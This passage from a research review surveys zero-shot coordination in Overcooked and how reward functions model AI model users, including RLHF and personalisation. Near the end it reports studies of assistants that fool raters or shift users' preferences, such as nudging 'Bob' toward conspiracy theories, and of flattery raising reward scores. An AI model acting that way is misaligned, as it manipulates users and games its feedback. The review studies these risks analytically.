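| TALENTS, MEP | 721 | 641 | 37 | 568 |
| TALENTS, event weights | 842 | 643 | 57 | 648 |
| Plain agent, FCP | 427 | 366 | 56 | 289 |
| Plain agent, MEP | 437 | 440 | 50 | 336 |
| Plain agent, event weights | 470 | 454 | 79 | 640 |

Event weights gave the best results for both agents in every kitchen. With them, the plain agent did almost as well as TALENTS in the ring. These results overstate the value of event weights, because the 12 test partners had also trained on them. Even so, a generative model depends on reward functions if they produced the variety it learns from.

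The two papers on TALENTS report the same human study, with identical statistics. Li, Shi and colleagues recruited 119 people and excluded those who were inactive. Each person played four-minute rounds with TALENTS, GAMMA and the plain agent in one of three kitchens. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either other agent. People also found TALENTS more fluent and trustworthy than the plain agent.

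### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained an agent only with itself instead of with a pool of partners. The agent trains only on the task reward, in a different kitchen each time, using a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. They call the method cross-environment cooperation (CEC).

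Jha and colleagues explain the idea with a small game in which two players must each step onto a different green square. If the squares never move, self-play can settle on "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner who learned the opposite. Randomizing the starting points and squares makes such a rule useless in most games, so the agent has to watch where its partner is going. With unfamiliar partners in a layout it had never seen, CEC scored 0.931, while a player who always responded perfectly would score 0.955. In their human study in Overcooked, CEC scored higher than agents trained with pools of partners, and people rated it above every other method for cooperation.

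Changing the layout does not remove every convention. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* tested CEC in a game where two players must meet at one of two goals. CEC performed well with new goal positions, but its score fell with new partners. Moving the goals doesn't determine which one players should choose, so agents from separate training runs can still learn to choose different goals.

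The same paper therefore combines the two kinds of variety in a method called CECP. It trains six partners through self-play across many kitchens, keeps early, middle and late versions of each, and trains the ego agent with these versions, also across many kitchens. The ego agent also learns to predict the next game state, which requires anticipating its partner's move. In two test kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, 73 people scored higher with this agent than with agents trained by FCP, MEP, CEC or two other methods. All of those agents except CEC's had trained in the two test kitchens, while the CECP agent had trained in neither.

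This result is evidence against the need for private rewards, since every CECP partner was trying to make as much soup as possible. The agent also didn't need an especially varied pool. In both kitchens, its partners' actions differed less from one another than those in any of the three other pools that the paper measured. But neither kitchen has tomatoes, and with only one recipe there is little room for preferences that conflict with the score. The paper found that the agent's internal representation tracked its partner's skill but not more specific intentions.

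### Partners from language models

In PopGen, a language model writes each partner as a program, so explicit instructions replace a reward function. Teiletche and colleagues tested PopGen's ego agents in Overcooked with four scripted partners designed without a language model. The results suggest that pools trained on the task reward can lack basic roles as well as unusual tastes. Most partners in the FCP pool fetched onions, so the FCP agent never learned to put an onion in a pot, and it scored zero with its worst partner. The PopGen agent averaged 31 points with its worst partner, compared with 11 for the best rival method, although its results varied widely between runs.

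Training required only a few distinct partners. Teiletche and colleagues kept the pool at eight members but varied how many were distinct. With one or two distinct partners, every ego agent failed completely with at least one test partner. Average scores rose until there were four distinct partners and then levelled off. Overcooked has only a few jobs to divide, so a richer task would probably require more distinct partners.

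Language models can also play directly, without first writing a program, but they use their own conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that such agents tend to justify whichever convention they choose as the only natural one. Even two copies of the same model coordinated poorly when they had different roles. Prompting one model to play many characters may therefore produce less dependable partners than the variety of characters suggests.

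### When a private reward is worth writing

A private reward can be useful in training even if it describes nobody. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, partners receive the game's score minus a penalty for coming close to an arbitrarily chosen state $\tilde{s}$ of the kitchen:

$$\tilde{R} = R - \frac{\alpha}{\lVert s' - \tilde{s}\rVert + \epsilon},$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A different blocked state forces a partner to find a different way of doing the same job. As training goes on, the method chooses fewer states whose loss would cripple the team, such as those involved in picking up a plate. Nobody supposes that people dislike the blocked states. Yet in the paper's study with 40 people, the resulting agent had the highest scores in all five kitchens, ahead of FCP, MEP, GAMMA and CEC, and it collided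 with people least often. When the ego agent trained without the penalised partners, its score in Counter Circuit with agents from other training runs fell from 168 to 38.

None of the human studies of TALENTS, CECP or state blocking included HSP, and the new method performed best in each, so they do not establish an overall ranking. Results for older methods also disagree. Jha and colleagues found that training in varied kitchens improved coordination with unfamiliar agents more than training with varied partners did, but in the state-blocking paper FCP outperformed CEC in three of four kitchens.

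The experiments suggest that a partner's preference is worth trying to describe when it lowers the score and changes what the ego agent needs to do. If a preference doesn't lower the score, training on the score may produce it anyway. A taste for tomatoes in Distant Tomato meets both conditions. Walking clockwise round a ring changes what the ego agent should do but barely lowers the score, so training with different random seeds can produce it without a private reward. A mild dislike of carrying dishes, in a kitchen where the other cook is happy to carry them, may neither lower the score nor require the ego agent to adapt.

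Yu and colleagues tested their agent with a tomato cook that was a short scripted program, which they could have put in the training pool instead. A partner trained with a reward function learns how to pursue its preference without a script, including when to wait and how to get around the other cook. But it may learn some other way to earn the reward, such as hoarding tomatoes. Private rewards are therefore most useful for preferences that are easy to state but hard to script.

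## Testing an agent with partners made from reward functions

Scripted test partners cover only the habits somebody thought to write down. ZSC-Eval draws its test partners from a large pool of policies trained on event weights. Wang and colleagues generate up to 194 candidates for a kitchen and train each one with a companion that approximates the best response to it. They choose a small, varied set of candidates and add an earlier checkpoint of each. The agent under test plays with every partner in the set, and ZSC-Eval compares its score with that of the partner's companion.

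### Choosing partners who need different responses

Partners can behave differently and still have the same best response. Suppose one stands in a corner all game and another carries dishes from counter to counter without getting in the way. The best response to both is to make soup alone, so a test with fifty such partners would measure little except solo cooking. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) calls such differences superficial. It also says that an agent is less likely to do well with a new teammate if the best response to that teammate differs from the best response to every teammate it trained with.

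Wang and colleagues therefore compare the best responses and not the partners themselves. For each candidate, they count how often each event happens in the companion's play during an average game, and write the counts as a list $\theta$. The similarity of two lists is their dot product, which multiplies the counts event by event and adds up the results. The *best-response diversity* of a set of partners is the determinant of the matrix of these similarities. For two partners, this is

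$$\det\begin{pmatrix}\theta_1\cdot\theta_1 & \theta_1\cdot\theta_2\\ \theta_2\cdot\theta_1 & \theta_2\cdot\theta_2\end{pmatrix} = (\theta_1\cdot\theta_1)(\theta_2\cdot\theta_2) - (\theta_1\cdot\theta_2)^2.$$

Take three partners and only two kinds of event:

| Partner | Onions the companion puts in the pot | Dishes the companion takes |
|---|---|---|
| A: dislikes onions | 18 | 1 |
| B: dislikes dishes | 3 | 6 |
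| C: dislikes onions, likes standing still | 17 | 2 |

For A and B, the determinant is $325 \times 45 - 60^2 = 11{,}025$. For A and C, it is only $325 \times 293 - 308^2 = 361$, because both need a companion who does nearly all the work with onions. For B and C, it is 9,216.

There are more than $10^{16}$ ways to choose ten partners from 194, so Wang and colleagues cannot check every set. They draw many sets at random, each with probability proportional to its determinant, and keep the set with the largest determinant. If we drew one pair from the example this way, we would get A and B 54% of the time, and A and C less than 2% of the time. In Coordination Ring, the partners they selected with this method used the counters more often than partners selected for differences in their own behaviour.

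The measure has three limitations. Two partners who do the same jobs in the same proportions have a determinant of zero, even if one works twice as fast. The determinant is also zero for any set with more partners than kinds of event, so a larger test needs a longer list of events. Because the counts are raw, a frequent event such as moving can outweigh a rare one such as delivering a soup. Yang and colleagues, who use the same selection method, first divide each count by the largest value for any candidate.

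### Scoring against the best response

An agent's *best-response proximity* with partner $\pi_w$ is

$$\frac{J(\pi, \pi_w)}{J(\text{BR}(\pi_w), \pi_w)},$$

its return with that partner divided by the companion's. The partners in Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *CooT*, a study from National Taiwan University that uses ZSC-Eval's method, show why the division matters. In Coordination Ring, the best response earned 140 with one partner and only 40 with another. An agent that earned 35 with each would have a proximity of $35/140 = 0.25$ with the first and $35/40 = 0.875$ with the second. Its average return would hide the fact that it nearly matched the best response in one case and wasted most of the opportunity in the other.

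The companion only approximates the best response, so a badly trained companion makes the tested agent look better than it is. In *CooT*, three of the 55 test partners earned nothing with their companions, and Wang, Chuang and colleagues excluded them because computing the ratio would have meant dividing by zero.

Wang and colleagues combine the results by taking the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. Suppose an agent's proximities with eight partners are 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9. The ordinary mean is 0.55, but the interquartile mean is 0.65, and it would still be 0.65 if the two zeros were 0.5. An agent can therefore fail completely with a quarter of its partners without lowering its score, which is a serious omission in a test of how agents cope with strangers. Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting the spread of the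 middle half, but that leaves out the same failures.

Both returns in the ratio count the game's points. The partner's private reward affects how the partner plays but is not included in the score, so the test measures how well a team scores given the partner's requirements, not how well the agent satisfies them.

### Results in nine kitchens and in football

Wang and colleagues tested self-play and six other methods in nine Overcooked layouts. FCP, MEP, HSP and the trajectory-diversity method TrajeDi train with a fixed pool of partners. The other two are COLE, which keeps adding to its pool to fix failures of cooperation, and E3T, whose training partner mixes the agent's own policy with random moves. Each agent played 50 games with each of 20 partners, or 30 in the layouts with asymmetric sides, and the team repeated this for five training runs.

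Wang and colleagues ranked the methods in each layout for three pool sizes, which gives 27 rankings. HSP came first in 13 of them and MEP in eight, while self-play came last in 22. The test distinguishes the methods better in some layouts than in others. In Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, two of the most widely used layouts, the methods scored about the same and even self-play did well. The differences were larger in layouts that require more passing of ingredients or have more recipes. Larger training pools clearly helped only in the layouts with several recipes.

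All the methods did worse with expert partners, meaning those whose self-play scores were above the median. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training pools contain too few different experts, and larger pools did help less with experts than with other partners. The score itself may also contribute, because an agent that cooks alone is already close to the best response when its partner does little, while the best response to an expert relies on a division of work that a stranger has to discover. Average returns could have hidden this weakness, because a skilled partner scores points whoever it plays with.

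Wang and colleagues also used a different kind of task, a football simulation in which three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper. The events are passes, catches and shots, so a partner with a weight of −5 on passing tends to keep the ball.

| Method | Best-response proximity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.20 | 0.14–0.24 |
| E3T | 0.66 | 0.59–0.74 |
| COLE | 0.75 | 0.69–0.84 |
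| FCP | 0.78 | 0.72–0.85 |
| MEP | 0.78 | 0.71–0.85 |
| HSP | 0.80 | 0.72–0.88 |
| TrajeDi | 0.81 | 0.75–0.89 |

Self-play is clearly worst, but the intervals for the top five overlap so much that the test does not establish an order among them.

### Comparison with people

The main evidence that these stand-ins resemble real partners is an experiment with human players. Wang and colleagues recruited 152 people aged 18 to 35 through a university platform and obtained valid data from 145, of whom 70 had played the commercial Overcooked game. Each person played one-minute rounds with seven agents in each of two kitchens, in random order. They knew the agents only by hat colour and ranked them as they played. The researchers asked them to score as high as possible and offered a small bonus for reaching 160 points.

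The table shows how five of the methods ranked when they played with people and with three kinds of simulated partner. The last column gives the *rank correlation* with the human results, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

| Kitchen | Tested with | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
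| | Event-weight partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| | Imitated people | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| | Event-weight partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| | Imitated people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

If $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks and there are $n$ methods, the correlation is

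$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

In Coordination Ring, the event-weight partners swap HSP and FCP, so $\sum d^2 = 2$ and $r_s = 1 - 12/120 = 0.90$.

With only five methods, high correlations are easy to get by chance. Five of the 120 possible orders, or about 4%, reach 0.90 (the exact match and the four that swap two neighbours). But every kind of test partner, including the least accurate, put self-play last. With self-play fixed in last place, only 24 orders remain, and four of them, or about 17%, reach 0.90.

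Leaving self-play out altogether gives a better idea of how well each test ranks the stronger methods:

| Tested with | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Event-weight partners | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Imitated people | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Self-play agents | 0.40 | −0.80 |

Event-weight partners still do best, but their advantage over imitated people comes entirely from Counter Circuit.

How the agents rank with human partners is also uncertain. Yu and colleagues' volunteers played with HSP, MEP and FCP in the same two kitchens. In Coordination Ring, they scored highest with MEP, then HSP, then FCP, which matches the order from Wang and colleagues' simulated partners but not from their human players. In Counter Circuit, Yu and colleagues' volunteers scored higher with MEP than with FCP, while Wang and colleagues' players scored higher with FCP. The two groups trained their agents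 separately and some of the margins were tiny, but the two human studies disagree about as much as the simulated partners and human players do.

Even a perfect rank correlation would not show that the stand-ins behave as people do. If the better training methods also produced agents that cook better alone, testing those agents with a partner that wandered at random could rank the methods correctly. A correct ranking is enough for choosing between training methods, but not for estimating how often a product will fail with its customers, which depends on what the customers do.

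To find out whether the stand-ins behave like people, researchers would have to compare the two directly, for example by counting how often each puts onions on counters or by testing how well the stand-ins predict a person's next move. Wang and colleagues did compare their partners' event counts, but with those of self-play agents and agents trained to imitate people. Their partners were the most varied, which they take as a sign that the partners approximate those an agent will meet in use. More variety makes it more likely that some stand-in resembles a given person, but it can also add partners that resemble no one. Li, Shi and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that the variety among event-weight partners is closer to that of human teams. That would be more relevant evidence, though a group can be as varied as people without behaving like them.

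The test could easily miss the habit of leaving plates on several counters, which stalled the agents in *OvercookedV2*. ZSC-Eval has no weight for this habit, so a stand-in will show it only if it serves some other preference.

### Whether the test favours HSP

HSP also trains its agent with partners made from event weights, and Wang and colleagues built ZSC-Eval on HSP's code. They describe the two methods as analogous, except that ZSC-Eval uses a narrower range of rewards and selects partners by best responses. HSP's 13 first places could therefore partly reflect practice with the kind of partner used in the test. Wang and colleagues make the same objection to earlier tests that used one method to generate both training and test partners.

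However, HSP missed first place in 14 of the 27 rankings. In Coordination Ring, the event-weight partners ranked MEP above HSP, as people did, but they placed HSP one rank higher than people did. The objection predicts this error. However, partners that imitate people, which are not built from event weights, produced the same order as the event-weight partners.

Wang, Chuang and colleagues checked whether agents could pass such a test by memorising how to respond to their training partners. They paired both training and test partners with companions trained for other partners, and the scores were low, so an agent that had only memorised responses would fail. Memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation for HSP's results, but practice could still teach an agent which kinds of preference to expect.

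Their study with people is harder to reconcile with the test. They developed an agent, also called CooT, that predicts the best response from records of its last five games with a partner. In Coordination Ring, 36 people each played eight rounds in a row with CooT, HSP, MEP and an agent that only imitates best responses.

| Agent | Average return with 10 stand-ins | Average return with 36 people |
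|---|---|---|
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| Imitation of best responses | 26.2 | 51.0 |

HSP came first with the stand-ins and last with people, and the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.4. Familiarity with event-weight partners cannot by itself explain HSP's lead, because CooT and the imitation agent had also learned from such partners, so the result supports the objection less strongly than it first appears to.

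Chance is a simpler explanation for the order of the top three. HSP's return with the stand-ins had a standard deviation of 10 between training runs, far more than the gaps between the three agents. When Wang, Chuang and colleagues repeated the test with two randomly chosen sets of partners, the order changed each time:

| Set of partners | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for diversity | HSP | MEP | CooT | Imitation |
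| Random set 1 | HSP | CooT | MEP | Imitation |
| Random set 2 | CooT | MEP | HSP | Imitation |

They describe the agents' relative performance as stable, but only the last-place agent stayed in the same position. Even that result did not hold with human partners, who scored about 10 points more with the imitation agent than with HSP. People may have adapted to the imitation agent over eight rounds, which the frozen stand-ins could not do.

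### Later tests with people

Yang and colleagues' October 2026 study avoids the circularity. They tested agents that see only the area around them, mainly in a game in which two players make burritos. Each candidate partner likes or dislikes each of the three jobs in one of three groups, such as chopping, cooking rice and grilling. This gives $3 \times 2^3 = 24$ candidates, from which they chose 12 test partners. They also ran a test in Overcooked with ZSC-Eval's event weights, and added the missing weight for fetching tomatoes.

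The paper compared three agents: GAMMA, GOAT, and its own agent, PIP. All three had trained with simulated partners based on MEP's, and never with event-weight partners. GOAT searches GAMMA's generated partners for ones the agent handles badly, while PIP estimates where an unseen partner is and what it will do next. Each of 66 people played a two-minute burrito game with each agent.

| Agent | Average return with stand-ins, four kitchens | Average return with people |
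|---|---|---|
| GAMMA | 72.3 | 355.7 |
| GOAT | 80.8 | 370.4 |
| PIP | 119.6 | 476.0 |

The three agents rank in the same order in both columns, although this would happen by chance one time in six. PIP outscored GOAT by 48% with stand-ins and by 29% with people, so the stand-ins predicted the ranking better than the size of the lead. Yang and colleagues report plain returns instead of best-response proximity, so kitchens and partners that allow high scores count for more.

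Other recent work uses different simulated partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* uses agents that imitate people and agents from other training methods. Besides scores, it reports the number of blocked moves per delivery, which can reveal poor cooperation even when the score is high. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, from November 2026, uses agents that imitate people and separately trained copies of each agent. In that study, CECP performed best with people and also with both kinds of simulated partner.

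An agent that is much better than its rivals will probably win with almost any kind of partner, so agreement between tests is weak evidence about which kind best substitutes for people. Tests that disagree are more informative. In Counter Circuit, event-weight partners predicted the human ranking better than partners that imitated people did, but in the *CooT* study, the agent that ranked first with event-weight partners was the one with which people scored lowest.

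## Describing the users of AI assistants by reward functions

The people who will use an AI assistant are also deployment-time partners, and most methods for training assistants describe what a user wants by a reward function. ZSC-Eval makes up its partners' rewards in advance, while developers of assistants usually try to learn the reward from what people do or say. Learning the reward removes some of the guesswork, but it still assumes that one exists.

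Some authors give a reason for thinking that reward functions can describe users. *Reinforcement Learning* quotes Sutton's hypothesis where it explains that users have to define the reward function. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) instead cites the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which in theory gives a designer "license to construct such functions". It adds that real preferences drift over time and depend on how a screen displays the options. Most of the methods below include the user's reward in the definition of the problem without any such argument.

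### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from what someone does to a reward that would explain it. Suppose a navigation assistant thinks a new driver is equally likely to prefer scenic roads or fast ones. A driver of the first kind values the coast road at 3 and the motorway at 1, and a driver of the second kind has these values reversed. If drivers choose with Boltzmann noise and $\beta = 1$, the first kind takes the coast road 88% of the time and the second kind 12%. After one trip along the coast, the probability that the driver likes scenery is

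$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.88,$$

and after two trips it is 98%. The same record could also come from habit, as with the walker who kept taking the longer route to work.

*Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships* (Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2019) describes a problem very close to zero-shot coordination. An assistant trains with a limited number of user types, each with its own reward function and way of behaving. After deployment, it meets a user of unknown type and sees the user's actions but no rewards. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an assistant with one fixed policy can do arbitrarily worse than one that knows the type. In one of their remedies, the assistant estimates the type from the user's actions and plays the best response to the nearest type from training.

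They also limit the damage from a wrong estimate. If the estimate is off by $\epsilon$, the assistant loses at most

$$\frac{\epsilon\, a\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{I\sqrt{2 b\, \epsilon}\; r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ measure how quickly rewards and behaviour change from one type to the next, $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $I$ measures how strongly the user's actions affect what happens. With $a = b = r_{\max} = 1$, a discount of 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the first term is 1 and the second is about $1{,}414 \times I$. Since no policy can earn more than 100 in total, the guarantee is trivial unless $I$ is below about 0.07. It is therefore most useful for assistants whose users hardly influence the outcome, and less useful in a shared kitchen, where the user's influence is strong.

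An assistant can also learn a person's reward function faster by choosing the situations in which it observes them. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, consider a person who walks through a maze to a target while an assistant unlocks doors without knowing where the target is. The assistant learns nothing by opening only one door, because the person has to use it wherever the target is, but it can learn from the person's choice between two doors that lead to different rooms. Kleine Büning and colleagues show that an assistant can learn the reward efficiently when its own policy has a large effect on what the person can do. However, their model assumes that the person sees the assistant's whole policy before each round and plans a response to it, which would be hard for a real user.

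### Assistance games

An *assistance game* treats learning about a person and helping them as one problem. The person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions and $\theta$ describes the goal. Only the person knows $\theta$. The assistant is rewarded for achieving what the person wants, whereas the ego agent in HSP maximises the game's score and helps with tomatoes only when that earns points.

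Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a large version in the block-building game Minecraft. The person sees a plan of a house and the assistant does not. Both players get a reward of 1 for each block placed or removed correctly, and −1 for each mistake. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. An assistant trained with PPO, the algorithm that Wang and colleagues use to train partners, learned to build almost nothing, because an assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly places wrong blocks early in training. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the goal and the person's next action, and the assistant used these predictions to plan ahead. With a simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158.

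The simulated person is another stand-in partner. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several kinds of stand-in with recordings of five people. A model's prediction error is lower when it assigns higher probabilities to what those people did.

| Simulated person | Prediction error, building alone | House finished after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
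| Maximises the reward (with planning) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitates people and plans for the reward | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The reward here was known exactly, but maximising it still gave a poor model of people. If the errors use natural logarithms, as is usual, a uniform guess over all 20,000 possible actions would score about 9.9, better than the PPO model. Combining imitation with the reward gave a model that built at a human pace, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train their final assistant.

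Real participants rated that assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. They also needed significantly fewer actions with it than when they built alone. This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from behaviour, but not that people's own goals have this form, because the researchers supplied the goal as a transparent blueprint projected into the game.

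### Rewards fitted to comparisons

Nobody can project a blueprint of a good answer to a question. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, start from the difficulty that users have only an implicit understanding of what they want, and propose learning a reward function from interaction with them. The best-known version is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which companies use to train chatbots. People see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. A *reward model*, usually a modified language model, then learns to give each response a score $r$ that fits these choices according to the Bradley–Terry formula:

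$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}.$$

Equal scores imply a 50% chance of choosing A, and a lead of 2 implies 88%. This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and $\beta = 1$. Training adjusts the scores to minimise

$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}\big),$$

averaged over all comparisons. The penalty is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Only differences matter, so adding the same number to every response to a request changes nothing.

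A second stage then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score higher. As Lambert and colleagues describe it, the reward model scores each response once, when it is complete, and the discount is 1. The "cumulative sum" in Sutton's hypothesis therefore has a single term. Laidlaw and colleagues object that scoring one response at a time discourages clarifying questions, whose benefit comes later in the conversation. They also point out that a response can get a high score by fooling the person who compares the responses. In an assistance game, the assistant gets no reward for fooling the person unless doing so serves the person's actual goal.

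In *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) identify a related weakness in group work. They prove that a model trained on preferences behaves optimally for some implicit reward, but is generally not optimal once a partner's suggestions can change what it does. In one example, four cards show U, S, 8 and 9, and a group must test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right cards to turn over are U and 9, but a partner suggests 8, and a reward for good contributions does not by itself teach a model which suggestions to ignore.

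### Pooling users who disagree

Developers usually fit one reward model to comparisons from many people. Suppose 60% of users favour response A by 2 and 40% favour response B by 5. The first group chooses A 88.1% of the time and the second 0.7% of the time, so the pooled share is

$$0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.007 \approx 0.53.$$

A 53% share for A corresponds to a score difference of $\ln(0.531/0.469) \approx +0.12$, but the average difference among users is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 5 = -0.8$. The reward model therefore ranks A above B, although B is better on average, and collecting more comparisons only makes the estimate of +0.12 more precise.

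The error arises because the formula levels off when one response is strongly favoured. Users who favour B by 5 already choose it 99.3% of the time, so favouring it by 50 would hardly change their choices. Each comparison records which response a user prefers, so the strength of the preference shows up only in how consistently they choose that response.

One can also object to the average because rewards have no natural scale, so the 2 and the 5 are not necessarily in the same units. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the units by assuming that everyone is equally noisy. If the second group's number is higher only because it answers more carefully, its 5 may represent a mild preference, and A could be the better choice for the population. We cannot tell from the comparisons whether this is so. Lambert and colleagues list the successful pooling of several users' preferences in one model among the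 field's *presumptions*, meaning common practices without a theoretical basis.

However, no choice of units makes a single ranking right for both groups. If we take the numbers at face value, giving everyone A is worth 0.8 less per user than giving everyone B, and giving each group its favourite is worth 1.2 more than giving everyone B. The disagreement also limits how well a pooled model can predict users' choices. Always guessing A is right 53% of the time, while guessing each user's favourite is right 93% of the time. Lambert and colleagues report that reward models agree with people on roughly 60% to 75% of comparisons, and suggest that such low figures may reflect differences between users. Careless answers and close calls would also lower agreement.

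### Keeping users apart

The obvious remedy is a reward function for each user, but most users supply too few comparisons to train one. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, researchers therefore assume that users differ in only a few respects. A common form is

$$r_u(x, y) = u_1 R_1(x, y) + \dots + u_k R_k(x, y),$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the response, $R_1, \dots, R_k$ are scores that all users share, and the weights $u$ belong to one user. These are event weights for conversations.

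A few answers can go a long way under this assumption. Suppose there are two shared scores, response A gets 3 and 1 on them, B gets 1 and 2, and a user's weights are $u$ and $1-u$. The user prefers A if

$$3u + (1-u) > u + 2(1-u), \quad\text{that is, if } u > \tfrac13.$$

If choices are reliable, one choice of A rules out a third of the possible users. Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) use the same idea in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* to estimate a user's weights from about ten answers. In tests, people preferred the personalised responses to the default responses of OpenAI's GPT-4o 67% of the time.

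Other methods describe the user in words. *EpiPersona* (2026) cites SynthesizeMe (Ryan and colleagues, 2025) as an example, which infers a written persona from a few of a user's interactions and checks it against others. Adding such personas made a language model 4.4% more accurate at predicting individual users' choices on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. That gain is far smaller than the jump from 53% to 93% in the example with two invented groups. Real users may disagree less than those groups, or a few interactions may reveal too little about each user.

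Once a developer has a user's personal reward, they can use it more cheaply than by training a chatbot for each user. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes a method in which a shared model writes several responses and the user's reward model picks the best. Learning the personal reward is harder if the data don't show who made which comparison, which is the problem *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) addresses. For example, if 53% of the comparisons of a single pair favor the same response, that result fits two opposed groups and a population of nearly indifferent people equally well.

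Real users are expensive, so researchers often test these methods with simulated ones. *PersonalLLM* (2024) scores eight responses to each request with ten existing reward models, and simulates each user by giving the ten models' scores random weights. A setting of the random draw controls how varied the users are. If it is very low, nearly every user has the same preferences as one of the ten models, and if it is high, the users become alike. *PAFO* (2026) uses this method to simulate 100 users with 20 comparisons each.

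As with event weights, this method cannot represent some people. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are never negative and always add up to 1. If all ten reward models score one response above another, every simulated user prefers the higher-scoring response. The simulated users therefore cannot include someone who dislikes the polished style that all ten models score higher.

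Language models can also simulate users. *PRISM-X* (2026) tests personalised training with both human users and simulated ones, which are language models prompted with a person's background and stated preferences to rank four assistants. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) tested each of its methods in 3,600 sessions with simulated users, and warns that these may be unrealistically patient or may enforce their preferences formulaically. A real user might give up if they had to make a request three times, so an assistant that needs three attempts could look better in simulation than in use.

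### Preferences that the assistant changes

All of these methods treat the user's reward as fixed while the assistant acts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what happens if it is not. In one of their examples, an assistant can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob at first rates each such step at −100. Seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the same step at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0 to the original Bob, three steps give these totals:

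| Who rates the steps | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 0 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 0 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 0 | 300 |

When developers choose a training method, they also choose a row, whether or not they notice. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time uses the second row, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the third row, because people judge a response after it has affected them. Flattery and misplaced confidence can therefore raise a response's score.

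One way to use the first row, which looks safest, is to learn a user's reward once and then hold it fixed. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers first meet him, the best policy under that reward is to keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Fixing the reward also does not always stop an assistant from influencing the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises his original reward pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

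If the state includes Bob's state of mind and enough history, each row of the table becomes an ordinary reward function, so the example does not refute the reward hypothesis. It does show that the hypothesis is no help in choosing between the rows. Carroll, Foote and colleagues similarly note that enlarging the state does not settle which version of Bob should count.

Making the assistant short-sighted helps in this case. If it plans only one or two steps ahead, showing conspiracy theories no longer beats doing nothing under the second row. But clickbait brings reward at once and loses the user's trust later, so it looks bad only over a longer horizon. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits questionable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious one allows only policies that every version of the user would rate at least as highly as inaction.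 A mathematics tutor could meet this standard if the student is glad of the lessons both before and after them, but for Bob the only policy that meets it is to do nothing.

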